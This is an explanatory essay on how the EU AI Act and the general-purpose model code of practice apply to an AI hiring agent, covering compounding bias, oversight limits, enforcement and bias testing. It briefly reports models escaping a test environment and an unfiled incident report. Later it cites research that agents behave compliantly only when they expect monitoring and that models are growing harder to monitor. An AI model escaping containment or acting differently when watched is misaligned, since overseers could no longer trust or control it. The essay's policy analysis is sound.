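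| Books eight interviews | Before the invitations go out | Who was turned down, and whether the times suit people with caring duties |

The agent has made about 6,400 choices. The recruiter would need nearly 36 hours to check them all at 20 seconds each. She could approve the eight interviews in ten minutes, but she would see only people who had passed every earlier step.

A woman who spent five years caring for a parent might never hear about the job, because the agent searched for people "currently working in retail". Unlike the applicant at number 212, she wouldn't even receive a rejection letter, so she would have no reason to ask for an explanation or complain.

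Small disadvantages can also add up. If people with career gaps are 80 percent as likely as others to get through each of three steps (the search, the ranking and the booking), they are about half as likely to get through all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A provider that tested each step separately against an 80 percent threshold would find nothing wrong.

### Duties on the company behind the model

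The company that made the language model has its own duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. Each provider must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

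Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm the models could cause. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. Signatories can rely on this code to show that they comply with the Act, as they can with the code on marking AI-generated content.

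Under the code, a provider identifies its model's risks, tests what the model can do, estimates the possible harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The tests must include using the model as part of a larger system with tools, because a model that only answers questions may behave differently from one that can send emails. Outside evaluators are involved, but the provider makes the decision. If the risk is too high, the provider must hold the model back or add safeguards and assess it again.

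Some providers have reserved the right to relax their own limits if a competitor releases an unsafe model first. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, told signatories in July that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

These decisions also depend on people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The AI Act is less specific about the supermarket's recruiter, who must have "necessary support".

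### What the model duties leave out

The code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Unfair treatment isn't on the list, though the Commission mentions threats to fundamental rights when it describes systemic risks, and providers must look for risks beyond the four. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler models have discriminated against job applicants, so a provider could conclude that biased hiring isn't a systemic risk.

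The code contains little about human oversight during use. It treats a model's ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific requirements in it for emergency stops or other ways to control agents.

That leaves most of the work to the software company that built the hiring agent. The model's provider must give the software company the information it needs to comply with the Act, but the detailed list of required disclosures does not explicitly mention discriminatory behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the general duty should still cover some fairness information. If courts disagree, the software company would have to test the model to find its biases.

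### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Sorainen (2026) reports that procedural rules adopted on 20 July cover access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model.

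Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Its capacity for closer checks is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

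The office also depends on companies to tell it about problems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November letter in which campaigners and researchers told EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify them.

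Lawyers disagree about how far the powers reach when a model causes harm before its release. The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. This disagreement matters less for the hiring agent, because the software company has to sell it before it can affect anyone's application.

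### Are agents high-risk?

The European Commission has published only brief guidance on AI agents in general. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. An agent may therefore fall under the Act's prohibitions, its transparency duties and, depending on the agent's use, its high-risk duties. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards classifying it as a systemic risk. The Commission calls these considerations "only preliminary". In November, members of the Advisory Forum, a body that advises on the AI Act, were still discussing whether to make agents one of their topics.

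The transparency duties already apply to agents. When the European Commission (2026) announced its guidelines on these duties, it named agents alongside chatbots as systems that interact with people. The 300 people the hiring agent messages must therefore be able to tell that a machine is writing to them, but the 5,700 it passed over receive no message and so no notice.

An agent sold for recruitment is clearly high-risk, like the ranking tool. A general office assistant is harder to classify because it can book flights, write reports and, if asked, find a store manager to hire. The draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat it as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions and contracts.

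Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this clarity, but it gives the assistant's provider an awkward choice. The provider must either meet the high-risk duties for a product that people mostly use to book flights, or forbid people to use it for hiring.

If the provider forbids this use and the recruiter goes ahead anyway, the supermarket may legally become the provider, because it has changed the system's purpose. It would then have to assess the risks, examine the data and produce the technical documentation for a product it did not build. The 2026 amendment normally obliges the original provider to help by supplying documents, explaining known weaknesses and giving access for tests. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, so the supermarket could have to meet all of a provider's duties without any right to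 that help.

Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI under the categories. The study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers agreed on the final text, so the current figure may be lower.

### Why watching and interrupting is not enough

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that people can monitor, override and safely stop a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this requirement assumes people can understand what an agent is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. An automatic stop needs a trigger chosen in advance, but an agent may do something nobody foresaw. Undoing the agent's actions requires a safe state to return to, which may no longer exist.

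For instance, the recruiter can cancel an interview, but she cannot undo a message that the agent sent to a candidate's work address once the candidate's current boss has read it. If she presses the stop button after the agent has sent the 300 messages, she only prevents it from sending more.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures without clearly requiring deployers to carry them out. This may be an overstatement, since deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe those measures. But if an instruction is as vague as "monitor the agent regularly", the supermarket could comply by doing very little.

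The supermarket could slow the agent down. Filling a store manager's job takes weeks, so holding the messages until the next morning would do little harm. The recruiter would then have time to stop them, though she would still have 300 to read. In a task such as responding to a cyberattack, the same delay might make an agent useless.

An authority investigating later may find it hard to establish whether anyone could have intervened. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains that an ordinary log may show when an agent acted and whether it had permission, but not whether a person had the authority and time to stop it. The hiring agent's log would therefore need to record who was on duty, what that person was allowed to change, and how long each message waited. Janssen has planned an experiment to test whether richer records help experts reach better findings, but has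 not reported results.

Janssen excludes fairness from this argument because fairness is a property of many decisions taken together. For example, a perfect record of one message cannot show that the agent wrote to too few women.

### Setting the limits in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. The overseer first sets rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. After the agent has worked within these limits, the overseer inspects its records and the reasons it gave, and revises the limits.

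Their example is an agent that handles the correspondence of the head of a research group. It answers dozens of messages an hour, so approving each one would defeat its purpose, while an occasional look at the totals could miss a breach of confidentiality. For the hiring agent, the recruiter might write:

- Do not exclude anyone because of a career gap or part-time work.
- If a profile is unclear, write to the person instead of leaving them out.
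- Show me the search criteria before you start, and the interview list before you invite anyone.
- Stop and ask me if people with career gaps are less than 80 percent as likely as others to reach the interview list.
- Record why you excluded each profile.

The fourth instruction applies to the whole process, so it would catch disadvantages that add up from one step to the next. The third still requires her to intervene while the agent is working. Baum and colleagues want to complement that kind of oversight with limits set in advance, not replace it.

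The idea draws on older research into automation. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. As machines do more by themselves, monitoring becomes harder, and planning and learning become more important. Managers delegate to employees similarly, but they can ask an employee whether she understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues see no guarantee that a conversation will correct an agent, so people have to spell out their purposes beforehand.

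This can go wrong in four ways. The recruiter may forget an important rule (a failure of specification, in Baum and colleagues' terms), the software may turn her rule into something she did not mean (translation), the agent may break the rule (compliance), or nobody may read the records afterwards (inspection). Knowing which failure occurred helps to find out who should have acted differently.

Their paper makes a philosophical argument and does not test whether setting limits in advance produces fairer results. Older systems do show that such choices have large effects. The threshold in Amsterdam's welfare model and the target shares in the Polish profiling program affected far more people than any caseworker's corrections did. But those choices were often bad, and an unwise limit given to an agent could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

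Baum and colleagues consider their approach arguably compatible with Article 14, but it would probably not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR by itself. If the agent rejects 82 of the 90 people who replied, those rejections may still be solely automated, because writing a general rule on Monday does not amount to reviewing individual applications.

They also argue that whoever sets the limits should be morally answerable for the result, even without being at fault, because she could have taken precautions. This seems reasonable for the head of a research group who chooses an agent for her own letters. But the recruiter did not choose her agent, and if the chain gives her ten minutes to write the limits, the chain should answer for them.

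### Could the values be built into the model?

A model trained to treat people fairly might need less supervision. Companies already try something like this. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI says its public "Model Spec" is part of the basis for its governance, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the company trains it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and these choices guide further training. The principles thus influence the model's behaviour in many situations that no specific rule covers. The training makes the desired behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

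EU law does not require companies to train models on a particular set of values, but they must document their training methods and what they designed the model to optimise for. The AI Office can ask to see this documentation. According to the European Commission, the bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities may require safeguards in an agent's design. The code of practice lists training a model to behave differently as one possible measure against systemic risks, but lets providers choose which measures are appropriate.

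The high-risk rules might reach further. Article 10 requires the software company to examine its training data for bias, but it is unclear whether this includes the data another company used to train the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing about privacy, think the article can be read to include that data. On a narrower reading, it covers only the data the software company used to adapt the model, so the check could miss bias the model learned earlier.

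### Who would choose the values?

At present, the model's developer mostly chooses the principles an AI agent follows. A principle such as "treat applicants fairly" is easy to agree on, but it leaves open whether the agent should select equal shares of men and women or give qualified people of both sexes the same chance. It also leaves open what the agent should do if a supermarket using it to hire asks for people with unbroken careers. The developer has to decide which requests the model should follow, question or refuse.

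Discrimination law limits these choices. If a developer trained its model to always prefer a woman over an equally qualified man, an employer that used it could breach the rule in *Kalanke*. The developer may be in California and have customers in dozens of countries with different laws. Any mistakes in the model's values would also affect every employer that uses it, whereas 100 recruiters have different prejudices.

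Lawmakers could write the principles themselves, but they would face the same disagreements, and their text might be out of date by the time it applied. A public process like the one behind the code of practice would be quicker. Independent experts chaired that process, and more than a thousand participants took part over nine months, but critics still complained that large American companies had too much influence. The supermarket and its employees' representatives could also set values for their own agent, within the law. They know the job better than a model developer does, though the supermarket has an interest in hiring cheaply and quickly.

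### Testing whether a model follows them

In one respect, a model is easier to test than a recruiter. The software company could give the agent 900 CVs with a career gap and 900 otherwise similar CVs without one, which would be enough to reliably detect a difference between selection rates of 15 and 20 percent. The agent could process them all overnight. A recruiter would need 90 hours at three minutes per CV, and she would soon guess the purpose of the test.

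The company would have to test the whole agent, because adding a search tool or a new instruction can change how the same model treats people. It would also have to repeat the test after important updates. These tests would be more useful than asking the model whether it is fair, or checking that its developer has published good principles.

But passing a test does not guarantee the same behaviour in use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. Reading the reasoning a model writes as it works can help reveal this, but it may become less useful. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models are losing several properties that make oversight possible. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic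 about similar reports, according to Uuk.

The supermarket should therefore also check what its agent does with real candidates. It can compare the 6,000 profiles with the 300 people who received a message, and those 300 with the eight who got an interview. If almost nobody with a career gap gets through, the supermarket has a reason to stop the agent, even if its written reasoning sounds fair.
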